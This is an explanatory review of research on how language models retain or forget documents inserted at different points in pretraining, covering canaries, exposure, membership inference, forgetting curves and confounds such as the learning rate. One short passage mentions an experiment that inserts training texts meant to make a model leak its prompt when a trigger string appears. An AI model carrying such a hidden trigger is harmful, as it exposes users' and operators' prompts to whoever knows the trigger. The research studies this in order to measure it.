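# Forgetting and persistence of documents inserted at different points in language model pretraining

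## How is a document inserted into pretraining, and how is its trace measured?

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when a developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The network goes through the corpus in a fixed order, usually shuffled, and usually only once, so the earlier a document appears, the more training follows it. Researchers who study persistence ask how much of a document's effect remains in the finished model and whether that depends on the document's place in the order.

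Much of this work comes from privacy research, where forgetting is welcome because a model that recites a credit card number from its training data is a liability. Developers who insert documents to teach a fact or shape a model's conduct want the model to retain them. Both groups need a text whose place in training they control. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) called such a text a canary. One of their canaries read "The random number is 281265017".

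### What happens in a training run

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log probability is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the negative log probability averaged over the text. In base 2, a token with probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 has a loss of three. Most training code uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. The log probability of a passage is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

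In one training step the program takes a batch of text, computes how the loss on that batch would change with each of the network's weights, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the batch loss

The factor η is the learning rate. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released sixteen open models, each trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 143,000 steps, with batches of 2,097,152 tokens. A document of 500 tokens is about one part in 4,000 of the batch for a single step. They also saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every 1,000 steps, which lets outsiders reconstruct how the models changed during training.

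Most optimizers use momentum, which carries part of each gradient into later steps, so a document's effect builds up over a short stretch. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, therefore look for the peak of the effect within 50 steps of the insertion. After 50 steps, at their momentum setting, the document's share in the updates has shrunk to about half of one per cent.

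The learning rate rises from near zero over the first steps of training (warm-up) and later falls (decay), often along a cosine curve, as in Pythia. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) instead lowers it linearly to zero over the last 10,000 of 100,000 steps. Under either schedule, a document in the last batches changes the weights far less than one seen soon after warm-up.

Pretraining is the first of several training phases. Many developers follow it with midtraining, a shorter phase with a selected data mix and often a renewed learning rate, and the two phases together produce the base model. Post-training on conversations, preferences or rewards then turns the base model into an assistant. Continued pretraining is next-token training added after base training has finished.

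### Three ways to put a text at a known point

The method that needs the least compute is to continue training from someone else's checkpoint. Chang and colleagues did this with OLMo, an open model whose developers published its checkpoints, optimizer states and data order. They resumed training at three points, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Each time they restored the schedule and the optimizer state, since a fresh optimizer would itself disturb training. They then continued on OLMo's own pretraining data, but replaced part of a batch with a passage about something invented, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 steps.

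Researchers can continue training from the same checkpoint twice, once with the inserted text and once without it, and attribute a difference between the resulting models to the text. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) train such a pair in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*. The design also works for a property spread over many documents. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, 7 per cent of the run, for four Pythia models, using the same data but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and found that measured gender bias fell.

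Experiments that resume training rarely track an inserted document for long. The curves of Chang and colleagues cover about 2,000 steps, but a document inserted in the first tenth of a run as long as Pythia's is followed by more than 128,000 steps. Any statement about the finished model based on such curves is therefore an extrapolation.

Training from scratch removes that gap but requires a full run. For the Hubble suite, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained six models in which the inserted texts appear during only one half or one quarter of the run, along with a control model without those texts. They also randomly chose how many times each text would appear, from 0 to 256, so the texts that appear zero times serve as a second control within the same model.

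Because full runs are expensive, experimenters put many insertions into one. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single run, altering 1.8 per cent of its tokens, and compared the resulting model with a matched model trained without the insertions. They acknowledge that one experiment could influence another, but they found negligible interactions when they tested for this in short continued-pretraining runs. Wei and colleagues likewise saw little interference when they trained separate models on separate kinds of inserted text. Canaries did appear to affect each other in fine-tuning, according to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of canaries in post-training. When canaries with 8 and 16 copies were added to a training set, the trace of the single-copy canaries grew markedly, although those canaries had not changed. This may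 be because fine-tuning sets are tiny (10,000 examples in this case), but the result is still a reason to check for interactions.

The third design inserts nothing. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define memorization as a causal effect: the model's log probability for a text it trained on at some step, minus the log probability the same model would have given had it never trained on that text. Nobody can observe the second quantity. They estimate it from held-out text, using a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences:

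memorization = (change on the trained batch) − (change on held-out text)

Both changes run from the checkpoint just before the batch to some later checkpoint. Suppose the average log probability of the batch rises by 30, while that of the held-out text rises by 25 because the model has improved at English in general. The estimate is the difference, 5. It is valid if the two groups would have improved by the same amount without the training step, and if the step had no effect before it happened. The first condition is plausible because Pythia's data are shuffled, and the second is almost trivially true.

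Lesci and colleagues applied this method to 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, at 96 checkpoints. It requires no training and covers a whole pass through the corpus, but it yields averages for groups of documents, not figures for single documents. It also depends on the training data being in random order. Without randomization, as Wei and colleagues point out, one can't tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it was simple or because it was frequent. And because a run has only one learning rate schedule, the method can't separate the effect of early position from that of a high learning rate.

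### Measures of the trace

The most sensitive measure is loss against a control. Loss alone proves little, because any decent model of English finds "Mary had a little lamb" probable whether or not the phrase was in its training data. The comparison has to be with a model that lacked the text, with similar texts that nobody inserted, or with the same model before the insertion. Chang and colleagues use the last of these for retainability, the share of the gain in log probability that is left after t further steps:

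retainability(t) = (log probability at peak + t − log probability before) / (log probability at peak − log probability before)

If a phrase's log-probability rises from −12 to −8 and later falls to −11, its retainability is 25 per cent. Any general improvement in the model in the meantime would wrongly count as retention, although this effect is probably small with invented facts and short runs.

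Membership inference uses a model's loss on a text to decide whether that text was in the training data. The simplest method classifies a text as a member if its loss falls below a fixed threshold. Because some texts are easy for every model to predict, better methods set a separate threshold for each text, using models trained with and without it. If half the candidates are members, guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. Identifying individual members is harder than detecting a difference in average loss, since a comparison of averages can reveal a small shift if there are enough texts.

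Exposure, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, needs a canary with a random part, such as a number. The experimenter ranks every value that part could have taken by the probability the model gives it, and computes

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true one)

With 2²⁰ candidates (about a million), the true canary has an exposure of 20 − 3 = 17 bits if it ranks 8th and the maximum of 20 bits if it ranks first. A canary that was never in the data has a median exposure of 1 bit, since it is equally likely to rank in either half of the list. The maximum depends on the number of candidates, so an exposure of 13 bits can be the maximum in one experiment and middling in another.

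Verbatim extraction asks for more, namely that the model produce the text. Biderman and colleagues prompt with the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and count it as memorized if the next 32 come out exactly. A canary can rank first among all candidates and still fail such a test. In the experiment with 281265017 the true number was the most probable of a billion, yet the most probable first digit after the prompt was 0, so a program that picks the likeliest token at each step would have gone wrong at once. With a proper search for the most probable whole sequence, and about 2³⁰ candidates, Carlini and colleagues never recovered a canary with exposure below 31 and always recovered one above 33. (The values can pass the ceiling of 30 because they come from a fitted curve.)

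Questions about a document's content can measure its trace without depending on the exact wording. Chang and colleagues wrote three kinds of fill-in sentences for each invented passage: one copied from it, one paraphrased, and one that requires combining several of its sentences. They scored the log probability of the missing phrase, which can show fairly small differences. Bordt and Pawelczyk also count correct answers, which is a coarser measure. With either measure, the results depend heavily on the prompt. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the larger Hubble models almost always supply a missing detail when the prompt contains most of the biography, but they do much worse when it contains only the person's name.

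The last measure is the model's behaviour. It is usually the least sensitive, since training on a document can lower the model's loss on that document long before it changes how the model behaves. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted texts meant to make a model repeat its prompt whenever a certain trigger string appears, then compared how much of the prompt it leaked with and without the trigger.

The ranking is a rule of thumb. For Wikipedia passages in one Hubble model, loss detected the insertion at 4 copies and the verbatim test only at 16, consistent with the ranking. But in the same suite, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on some benchmarks.

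Whether a document counts as forgotten can therefore depend on the test. Jagielski and colleagues say that a training procedure has forgotten an example if, k steps after its last use, a given attack succeeds at no more than a given rate. They trained a small image classifier on which ordinary membership inference gradually failed, while an attacker who knew the full data and the batch order, and could replay the training, still identified early examples almost perfectly. Results also differ by test in a less artificial setting, the Pythia language models. Biderman and colleagues used a 32-token recitation test and found memorized sequences spread evenly over the run. Lesci and colleagues used log probabilities on the same models and found that the latest batches left the strongest trace. They attributed the disagreement to the metric and the statistics.

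The definition also counts an example as forgotten if the model never memorized it, which can happen even after many repetitions. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a model to output four-digit codes that were visible in its input. After 64 repetitions it copied the codes perfectly, but with the input blanked out the median exposure was still below 1.2. A claim about forgetting therefore needs a measurement soon after the insertion as well as one at the end.

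### What can pass for an effect of position

If a canary inserted in the last quarter of a run leaves more trace than one inserted in the first, position is one explanation, but four other quantities may have changed along with it.

Dose is the number of copies or tokens of the inserted material. Most experimenters hold it fixed when they compare placements. When they vary it, they usually change the rest of the data too, because each added copy replaces other text in a run of fixed length. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, canaries made up 46 per cent of the training examples at the highest dose.

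Density is the share of inserted material within the insertion window, and it can change while the dose stays the same. The Hubble insertions total 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08 per cent of a 100-billion-token run, but about 0.32 per cent of a quarter of that run if they are all placed there. Density is therefore a confound when comparing insertion in one quarter with insertion across the full run, but not when comparing one quarter with another.

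The learning rate at insertion can reverse a result outright. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave canaries eight appearances each in the first, middle or last fifth of a fine-tuning run, under two schedules. The median exposures, out of a possible 13.29, were:

| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Cosine decay | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

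With a constant learning rate, late canaries leave a much stronger trace than early ones, but with decay they leave almost none. The two recipes were chosen for task performance, so they may differ in more than the shape of the schedule. However, the direction also reversed in four vision-language models for which the peak rate and warm-up were matched. These experiments used fine-tuning over a few hundred steps, so the size of the effect may not carry over to pretraining.

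The amount of training that follows insertion is the hardest of the four to separate from position, because in a finished model an early document has always been followed by more training. An experimenter can compare documents after equal amounts of further training, which shows whether early documents fade faster, or at the end of the run, which shows how much of each is left. The results can differ, because a model could forget early and late documents at the same speed and still retain more of the late ones. The estimates of Lesci and colleagues allow both comparisons, since they cover every pair of a training step and a later checkpoint.

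In an ordinary run with a decaying schedule, a document's position determines both the learning rate when the model sees it and the amount of training that remains, so the effects of the two can't be separated without changing the run itself. Chang and colleagues continued all three of their OLMo checkpoints at the same constant learning rate, so that differences in how readily the model learned new facts could not come from the schedule.

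## How fast does a model forget a document it no longer sees?

A model loses much of what it gained from a document within a few hundred steps of last seeing it, and loses the rest more and more slowly. The basic measurements date from 2022 and 2024. Work from 2025 and 2026 repeated one of them with a proper control and examined the cause more closely. It is less certain how long the last part of the gain survives, or whether it ever disappears completely, because few experimenters kept training long enough to find out.

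### How long an attack can still detect a canary

Jagielski and colleagues define forgetting by the failure of an attack, and they measured its speed with two procedures. In INJECT, they trained normally up to a chosen step, updated the model on a set of marked examples, and returned to normal training. This imitates a long run in which each document appears once. In POISON, they mixed the marked examples into the data from the start, trained on the mixture for a while, then removed the marked examples and continued training. This imitates fine-tuning, where the original data no longer appear. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the two procedures gave similar forgetting curves as long as the model saw each example ten times.

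They trained a small language model, with 110 million parameters, for one pass through C4, a cleaned web corpus. The run took 83,216 steps of 4,096 examples each. They inserted a full batch of canaries 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the way through the run. Each batch held 256 different strings of random tokens, with between 1 and 100 copies of each.

The canaries reached an exposure of 2 bits and fell back to 1 bit, the value for a canary the model never saw, within 10,000 steps. A canary inserted a tenth of the way through the run was therefore undetectable by the 22 per cent point at the latest. But an exposure of 2 bits only places the true canary at the edge of the top quarter of the candidates, so the experiment mostly shows a small model forgetting something it had barely memorized.

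More strongly memorized examples took longer to forget. The same researchers trained a speech recognition model on LibriSpeech, a set of recorded readings, and added canaries, which were synthetic recordings of random word sequences. They removed the canaries at step 50,000 of 100,000. For canaries with 20 copies in the data, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 bits in the first 10,000 steps after removal, then to roughly 2 over the next 40,000. More than two thirds of the drop came in the first fifth of the remaining training.

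On ImageNet they measured the precision of membership inference, which is the share of examples flagged as training data that really were in the training set. Precision took about 20,000 steps to drop below 70 per cent for images the model had seen ten times, but was already below that level after 200 steps for images it had seen once. Besides repetition, the difficulty of an example mattered most. Images that are hard for a fully trained model were forgotten more slowly than easy ones. Momentum, the overall learning rate and model size made little difference, except that the largest network forgot hard images more slowly.

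The time of injection had no consistent effect on how fast models forgot. On ImageNet, examples injected in epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data) were forgotten faster than those injected later, but injection time made little difference between epochs 40 and 80. The language model forgot canaries injected 10 per cent and 50 per cent of the way through training at about the same speed. The speech model forgot canaries more slowly when they were removed later, but it had also been trained on those canaries more times.

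The time of injection had a large effect only when the learning rate changed suddenly. The ImageNet recipe cut the rate tenfold at epoch 60, and the model forgot examples injected just before the cut much more slowly because every later update was a tenth as large. For about two epochs after the cut, the model forgot new examples unusually fast, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to a temporary instability.

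### Why further training erases a document

Nothing in the training procedure deletes a document. Later updates move the weights for other reasons, and the document's effect gets lost along the way. Jagielski and colleagues explain this with a model that consists of a single number θ, which training moves towards the average of the examples x:

new θ = θ − 2η(θ − x) = (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx

Suppose two runs start from the same θ, but the first example is v in one run and −v in the other. If both runs then see the same examples in the same order, the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − 2η at every step, so it shrinks but never reaches zero. An observer who knows all the later examples can therefore always tell the runs apart. This is why an attacker who replays all of training can still identify early examples long after ordinary attacks fail.

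An observer who doesn't know the later examples is in a different position. Those examples scatter θ at random, and the scatter does not shrink. With η = 0.05 the gap starts at 0.2v and is down to about 0.001v after 50 steps, while the scatter stays at about 0.23 standard deviations of the data. Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound on the Rényi divergence, a measure of how well anyone could distinguish the two runs from the final θ. For order α, after k steps, it is at most

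(2α / k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance of the data. The bound falls as training goes on and is higher when v is an outlier, which agrees with the slow forgetting of hard examples. Forgetting in this sense depends on what the observer knows: the document's effect is still in θ, but nobody can separate it from the effect of everything else.

The argument relies on θ having one best value that every run moves towards. When training can end in several states, a single example can permanently determine which one it reaches. The paper illustrates this with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k groups by assigning each point to the nearest group centre and then moving each centre to the average of its points.

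The researchers set k to 2. In the first stage, the data are ten points near −1 and ten near 1, with or without an extra point at −0.01. The border between the groups lies at about 0 without the extra point. Adding it moves the left centre from −1 to about −0.91 and the border to about 0.045. In the second stage, the researchers add 100 points around each of −1, 0.03 and 1. The middle cluster now falls mostly in the left group if the extra point was present, and mostly in the right group otherwise. Either arrangement then stays stable, however many points follow. In 200 trials, the researchers could tell with 97 per cent accuracy from the final grouping whether the extra point had been present.

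Like k-means, a neural network can settle into different states, so some early influences may not fade. But the curves for Jagielski and colleagues' own networks look like those of the single-number model. The researchers leave open whether a better attack, one that exploits the path of training, would find more remaining influence.

Random scatter may not be the whole cause either. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, ask whether the updates from other data push against a memorized text or merely past it. They split the change in a text's loss at each step into contributions from every training sequence and from weight decay, a small pull of all weights towards zero. Each contribution is a product:

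change in loss = −(sensitivity of the text's loss) × (size of the update) × (cosine of the angle between them)

When the cosine is positive, the update improves the model's prediction of the text. A negative cosine means the update makes the prediction worse, which is forgetting, and a cosine near zero means the prediction barely changes.

They applied this to Pythia models, using four groups of 32 sequences. One group held texts that occur more than five times in the corpus and that the finished model recites. From about step 256, the other training data pushed against these texts, and the push kept growing until the end of training. For memorized texts that occur at most five times, the average push was close to zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the model keeps overwriting heavily duplicated texts, mainly in its lower layers, and would forget them without the duplicates, while some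 rare texts are stored where other updates hardly affect them.

However, they chose the rare texts because the finished model could still recite them, so the sample includes only texts that survived. This is evidence that a text can escape forgetting after a handful of appearances, but not of how often this happens. Low opposition isn't enough for a text to survive, because rare texts that the model did not memorize also met hardly any opposition. The memorized texts gained more from their own appearances, with an average cosine of about 0.25, compared with 0.18 for those not memorized. The method also has to simulate the updates, because Pythia's developers did not release the optimizer states.

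### How quickly invented facts fade

Chang and colleagues provide a forgetting curve for the log probability of invented facts, which is easier to calculate with than the declines in exposure and attack precision. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages and inserted them into OLMo's training data. Forty passages appeared ten times verbatim, 40 appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and 40 appeared once. Each passage came with 15 fill-in sentences, of which five were copied, five paraphrased and five composed. Training continued for about 1,600 steps after the last insertion.

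Besides retainability, they measure the immediate gain, which they call effectivity:

effectivity = (log probability at the peak after an insertion) − (log probability just before it)

Each insertion produced a jump, followed by a decline that began within 50 steps. The first encounter with a passage gave the largest jump, and later encounters gave smaller jumps of roughly equal size. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per encounter than the 1-billion-parameter model. Further pretraining did not increase the gain, which was no larger for a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens than for one trained on 170 billion. How much a model finally learns about a fact depends on how much of each jump remains at the next encounter.

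The earliest checkpoint of the smaller model was an exception, because its log probabilities fluctuated so much that most of the fits failed. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain amount of training before it can acquire facts stably, and that smaller models may need more. They did not test the very start of pretraining.

To describe the decline, they plot retainability R against the logarithm of t, the number of steps since the last peak. The points lie close to a straight line. The fit explains more than 80 per cent of the variance for copied and paraphrased sentences and more than 65 per cent for composed ones. They call the slope of the line the decay constant, a:

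R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

The table gives *a* for the larger model. The number in brackets is how many billions of tokens after the last peak the extended line reaches zero.

| Passage inserted as | Sentence tested | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical copies | Copied | 0.26 (102) | 0.25 (105) | 0.20 (389) |
| Ten identical copies | Paraphrased | 0.24 (72) | 0.25 (95) | 0.21 (214) |
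| Ten identical copies | Composed | 0.18 (224) | 0.20 (209) | 0.16 (708) |
| Ten paraphrases | Copied | 0.20 (219) | 0.21 (234) | 0.18 (1,148) |
| Ten paraphrases | Paraphrased | 0.20 (275) | 0.23 (87) | 0.21 (295) |
| Ten paraphrases | Composed | 0.14 (1,122) | 0.15 (759) | 0.19 (251) |

Composed facts mostly fade more slowly than copied sentences, although the model also gains least on them in the first place.

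When a document is repeated in identical copies, the latest checkpoint forgets it more slowly than the two earlier ones. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which had fallen from 0.000280 at the first checkpoint to 0.000101 at the last. In their control runs with a constant learning rate, the decay constants for copied sentences were 0.29, 0.30 and 0.35, so the latest checkpoint no longer forgot more slowly.

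The control also used a smaller batch, 128 sequences instead of 2,048, to save compute. In a separate experiment with the small batch, each checkpoint kept its own learning rate, and the constants were 0.26, 0.31 and 0.30. The late checkpoint again had no advantage, even though its learning rate was still the lowest. The smaller batch alone may therefore have removed the advantage, so the control doesn't establish that the learning rate caused it. A lower learning rate is still the natural explanation, because smaller updates disturb the weights less.

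Ten identical copies raise the log probability more than ten paraphrases do, even on the paraphrased and composed questions, but about 1,100 steps after the final insertion the two sets of passages are at a similar level. Chang and colleagues take this as one reason why removing duplicates from a corpus improves models, because what a model learns from repeated wording fades faster and, while it lasts, favours reciting the passage over using the fact.

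The evidence that identical copies fade faster than paraphrases is uneven, though. In the larger model, paraphrasing lowers the decay constant in most comparisons, but not for composed facts at the last checkpoint. In the smaller model at 500 billion tokens, the constants for copied and paraphrased sentences are higher after training on paraphrases (0.26 for both) than after training on identical copies (0.24 and 0.22). With small batches, the constants hardly differ between the two formats. Someone choosing between the formats can expect similar end levels in the larger model, but can't assume that paraphrased material generally fades more slowly.

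### A straight line in log time

Chang and colleagues call their curve a power law, but they fit a straight line against log t. That line falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in time, so it reaches zero at a finite time. A power law, R = C · t^(−b), instead multiplies what is left by the same factor with every tenfold increase, so it approaches zero but never reaches it.

Using the line requires knowing the base of its logarithm, which the paper's list of zero points shows to be 10. For copied sentences after ten identical copies, at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the zero point is 11.02 in units of "log(Tokens)". With natural logarithms, 11.02 would mean about 61,000 tokens, less than 2 per cent of one 4.2-million-token batch. In base 10, it means 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps.

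The slope must also be for base-10 logarithms. With a = 0.25 and a zero at 25,000 steps, the line passes through R = 1 at 2.5 steps, close to the peak, as it should. With natural logarithms, retainability would be above 100 per cent for the first 450 steps.

For this case the curve is therefore

R(t) = 0.25 · log₁₀(25,000 / t)

Suppose the ten insertions have raised the log probability of a phrase from −12 to −8, a gain of 4. After 25 steps the formula gives R = 0.75, so the log probability is −9. It falls to −10 after 250 steps, when half the gain is left, and to −11 after 2,500, when a quarter is left. At 25,000 steps it is back at −12. The model loses the first quarter of the gain in 25 steps but takes 22,500 steps to lose the last quarter.

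Because the measurements stop at about 1,600 steps, where the formula gives R = 0.30, the rest of this calculation is extrapolation by a factor of about 16. Other curves that agree with it in the measured range part company later. Here is the share of the gain left under three shapes, with the power law and the exponential (which has a fixed half-life) set to match the line at 250 and 2,500 steps:

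| Steps since the peak | Straight line in log time | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75% | 100% | 54% |
| 250 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 12.5% | 0.02% |
| 250,000 | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |

A single exponential fits the data poorly because the measured losses slow down too much. Experiments of this length can't distinguish the line from the power law with any confidence, and that is the distinction that matters for a document inserted early in a long run. Even if the line is right, its zero points are unreliable. Those in the table of decay constants range from 72 billion to more than 1.1 trillion tokens, a factor of 16, although the slopes behind them differ by less than a factor of two.

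### How often a fact has to come back

Chang and colleagues use the zero point to derive a "learnability threshold", the longest interval between encounters at which a model can still learn a fact. If the fact comes back before its gain has disappeared, the new gain adds to what is left, and over many encounters the fact's probability can rise until the model produces it without being prompted with the original wording. If the interval is longer, every encounter starts from nothing, and the model never learns the fact however long training lasts. This would explain why language models know little about obscure subjects.

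As a rough illustration, a zero point of 105 billion tokens corresponds to about 14 evenly spaced appearances in a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. But the slopes come from passages that the model saw ten times within 1,000 steps, and the effect of a single encounter may fade at a different rate. Chang and colleagues warn that the real threshold need not equal the fitted zero point and will probably differ between kinds of facts, partly because related facts elsewhere in the corpus can help. They did not test the threshold by inserting facts at intervals above and below it. If forgetting followed a power law, or stopped above zero, there would be no sharp threshold, and facts would accumulate at different speeds.

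They also argue that small batches lower the threshold. With 128 sequences instead of 2,048, the zero point for copied sentences at the 500-billion-token checkpoint fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. Much of that drop occurs because each step covers a sixteenth as many tokens. Measured in steps, the zero point fell from about 25,000 to 11,000. It fell more steeply at the latest checkpoint, from 93,000 to 16,000, but rose at the earliest, from 24,000 to 33,000. So a model trained with small batches forgets a fact after fewer tokens, but it is unclear whether each update causes more forgetting. This experiment also started with a fresh optimizer state, which disturbed the first steps.

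### Zero or a floor?

The main evidence that forgetting levels off comes from Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters for many epochs on WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. At some checkpoint, they trained the model once on a held-out set, then resumed normal training. They measured the share of tokens in that set for which the model's first choice was correct. This share dropped quickly and then flattened out. They call its lowest value the forgetting baseline.

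The baseline was higher in larger models, and the researchers conclude that larger models forget less. It was nearly the same whether the insertion came at epoch 14, 39 or 63. Repeating the insertion before resuming normal training raised the baseline by around one percentage point, while spacing out the repetitions changed it by only about a tenth of a point.

A score above zero on this measure doesn't necessarily show memory, because models also correctly predict many of the next words in unfamiliar text, and larger models predict more of them. Tirumala and colleagues do not subtract these predictions from the baseline, so both the baseline and its rise with model size could come from general skill. The effect of repetition is better evidence of a lasting trace, because it compares different numbers of exposures for the same text and model size, though this effect is much smaller than the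 baseline.

Forgetting may continue after accuracy levels off. In the same experiments, the model's perplexity on the inserted text (the exponential of its loss) often kept rising after that point. Part of the rise may be overfitting, since the model was trained repeatedly on a small corpus. On ImageNet, Jagielski and colleagues found that accuracy on examples with ten repetitions settled by about 20,000 steps, when membership inference still had a precision of around 70 per cent.

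Eichin and colleagues also provide support for the claim that larger models forget less. They found that other training data and weight decay counteract memorized texts less strongly as Pythia models get larger. However, they disagree with Tirumala and colleagues' claim that larger models also memorize faster.

Bordt and Pawelczyk add the missing control, a matched model that never saw the inserted text. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, replaced whole batches with other text of the same kind at every tenth of training, and compared its loss on the inserted batches with the matched model's. The loss was lowest about 25 steps after the batch, presumably because of momentum, and then rose until it equalled the matched model's. They show this for batches inserted at 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the run. The loss returned to that level faster than in the Pagliardini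 et al. experiment they were replicating, and they suspect that model size and batch size affect the speed.

For ordinary text that a model sees once, the best-controlled curve falls to zero, at least when measured by average loss. Each of these batches contains about two million tokens, so a few retained sequences, such as those Eichin and colleagues studied, would hardly change the average. Whether models eventually forget repeated or unusual text completely is still an open question. Even 50,000 steps after their removal, the speech canaries with 20 copies were slightly above the baseline. On ImageNet, membership inference still had a precision of about 65 per cent ten epochs after the model had seen an image ten times in a row.

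## Are documents from early in a run retained less than documents from late in it?

Documents from early in the run were retained less in the one pretraining experiment that tested this directly. Wei and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters had not memorized texts it saw only in the first quarter of its run. It memorized the same texts better when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. Researchers who study existing models without inserting texts report mixed results. Some find that order makes no difference, some that models retain more from late documents, and some that models retain best what they memorize early. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "early".

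### How the Hubble texts got their places

Wei and colleagues built the Hubble suite to study three risks of memorization: copyright infringement, leaks of personal information, and test questions that end up in the training data. The base corpus is a filtered collection of web pages from DataComp-LM, a project that compares ways of selecting training data. The timing runs use 100 billion tokens of it, which the model reads in 48,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Into this corpus the researchers inserted texts of five kinds:

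| Inserted text | Source | Test of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Passages of 1,000 characters | Popular and little-read books from Project Gutenberg; Wikipedia articles newer than the corpus | Log probability, adjusted for length |
| One of two sentences that mean the same | News headlines, Quora questions, Wikipedia | Does the model find the inserted sentence more probable than its twin? |
| Biographies | Invented people based on the YAGO database; cases from the European Court of Human Rights | Filling in a missing personal detail |
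| Chats between people playing assigned characters | Personachat | Matching a username to a character, with ten candidates |
| Test questions with their answers | PopQA, WinoGrande, MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA | Accuracy |

Each text was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, though the smaller collections used only some of these numbers. Fewer texts were assigned the higher numbers, with about 28 texts at 0 copies for every text at 256.

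To insert a copy, a program picks a 2,048-token sequence from a batch, places the text between two documents in it, and trims the sequence back to its original length. It never splits an inserted text or puts more than one in a sequence. The text therefore appears in training as any other document would, and the surrounding data stay almost the same, and in the same order, as in the control run.

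The researchers also searched the corpus for existing copies of the inserted texts and deleted 7,540 overlapping documents, less than 0.002 per cent of the total. For very short texts, which match many documents by chance, they dropped the inserted text instead. Removing duplicates is important for the timing runs, because we can learn little about early placement from a text inserted only in the first quarter of training if a web page repeats it in the third.

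Random assignment did not fully separate the dose groups in ELLie, one of two additional test sets. Many ELLie examples share their first sentence with other examples, and copies of related examples were assigned to different dose groups. Models then did well on examples that had supposedly never appeared, so Wei and colleagues ruled out ELLie for comparing doses. They also did not use it in any of their published timing plots.

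### First quarter against last quarter

The six timing models differ only in when the texts were inserted. At the end of training, the model trained on the texts only in the first quarter of the run had not memorized them. The model trained on them only in the last quarter had memorized more of them, and would recite more of them, than the model trained on them throughout the run. Wei and colleagues plot the comparison but give no table of values, and they draw this conclusion for all the kinds of text together.

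A low final score could also mean that the model never learned the early texts. To check this, the researchers tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps on the Wikipedia passages and one set of sentence pairs, using texts with 256 copies. In all four runs whose window closes before the end of training, scores rise while the texts are still appearing, peak once the last copies have appeared, and then fall. So the model learned the early texts and later forgot them, at least for these two kinds of text.

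The first quarter of Hubble's run ends 36,000 steps before the run does, whereas Chang and colleagues could follow their invented facts for only about 1,600 steps. Their straight line for copied sentences, at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, reaches zero after about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens. Because Hubble's batches are half as large as OLMo's, the line predicts that a first-quarter text should keep none of its gain if the distance is counted in steps, but about 4 per cent if it is counted in tokens. Both predictions fit what Wei and colleagues found, although their model is smaller than OLMo and saw the texts many more times.

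"Not memorized" here means that the tests listed above detected no memorization. Wei and colleagues describe these tests as lower bounds, so a more sensitive attack might find some. The tests also detect little when a text has few copies. In a Hubble model of the same size trained on 500 billion tokens, a loss-based attack barely distinguishes book passages seen once from unseen ones, even though the passages could appear anywhere in training. It scores 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For passages with 256 copies, it scores 0.999. Comparing placements is therefore more informative for texts with many copies than for a document that a model reads once.

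The experiment also has only one model per window, so it cannot show how much the result would vary with a different random start. All six models are small. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble models memorize texts from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones do, and Tirumala and colleagues concluded that larger models forget less, but Wei and colleagues trained no 8-billion-parameter model with restricted windows. A larger model might retain some of the first-quarter texts, but a commercial run also continues for much longer after its first quarter. Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as these models.

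### What a narrower window changes

The last-quarter model may have memorized more than the full-run model because its texts were inserted closer together. An average batch of 1,024 sequences contains 17 inserted texts in the full-run model and about 68 in a quarter-run model during its insertion window. A text with 256 copies appears roughly every 190 steps in the full-run model and every 47 steps in a quarter-run model's window.

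Recency is a simpler explanation than density, however. When 256 copies are spread evenly over the run, about 64 fall in the last quarter and 192 come earlier. If the model forgets most of what it gained from the earlier copies, the comparison is mainly between 256 recent copies and 64 recent copies. The last-quarter model would then do better even if bunching the copies together had no effect.

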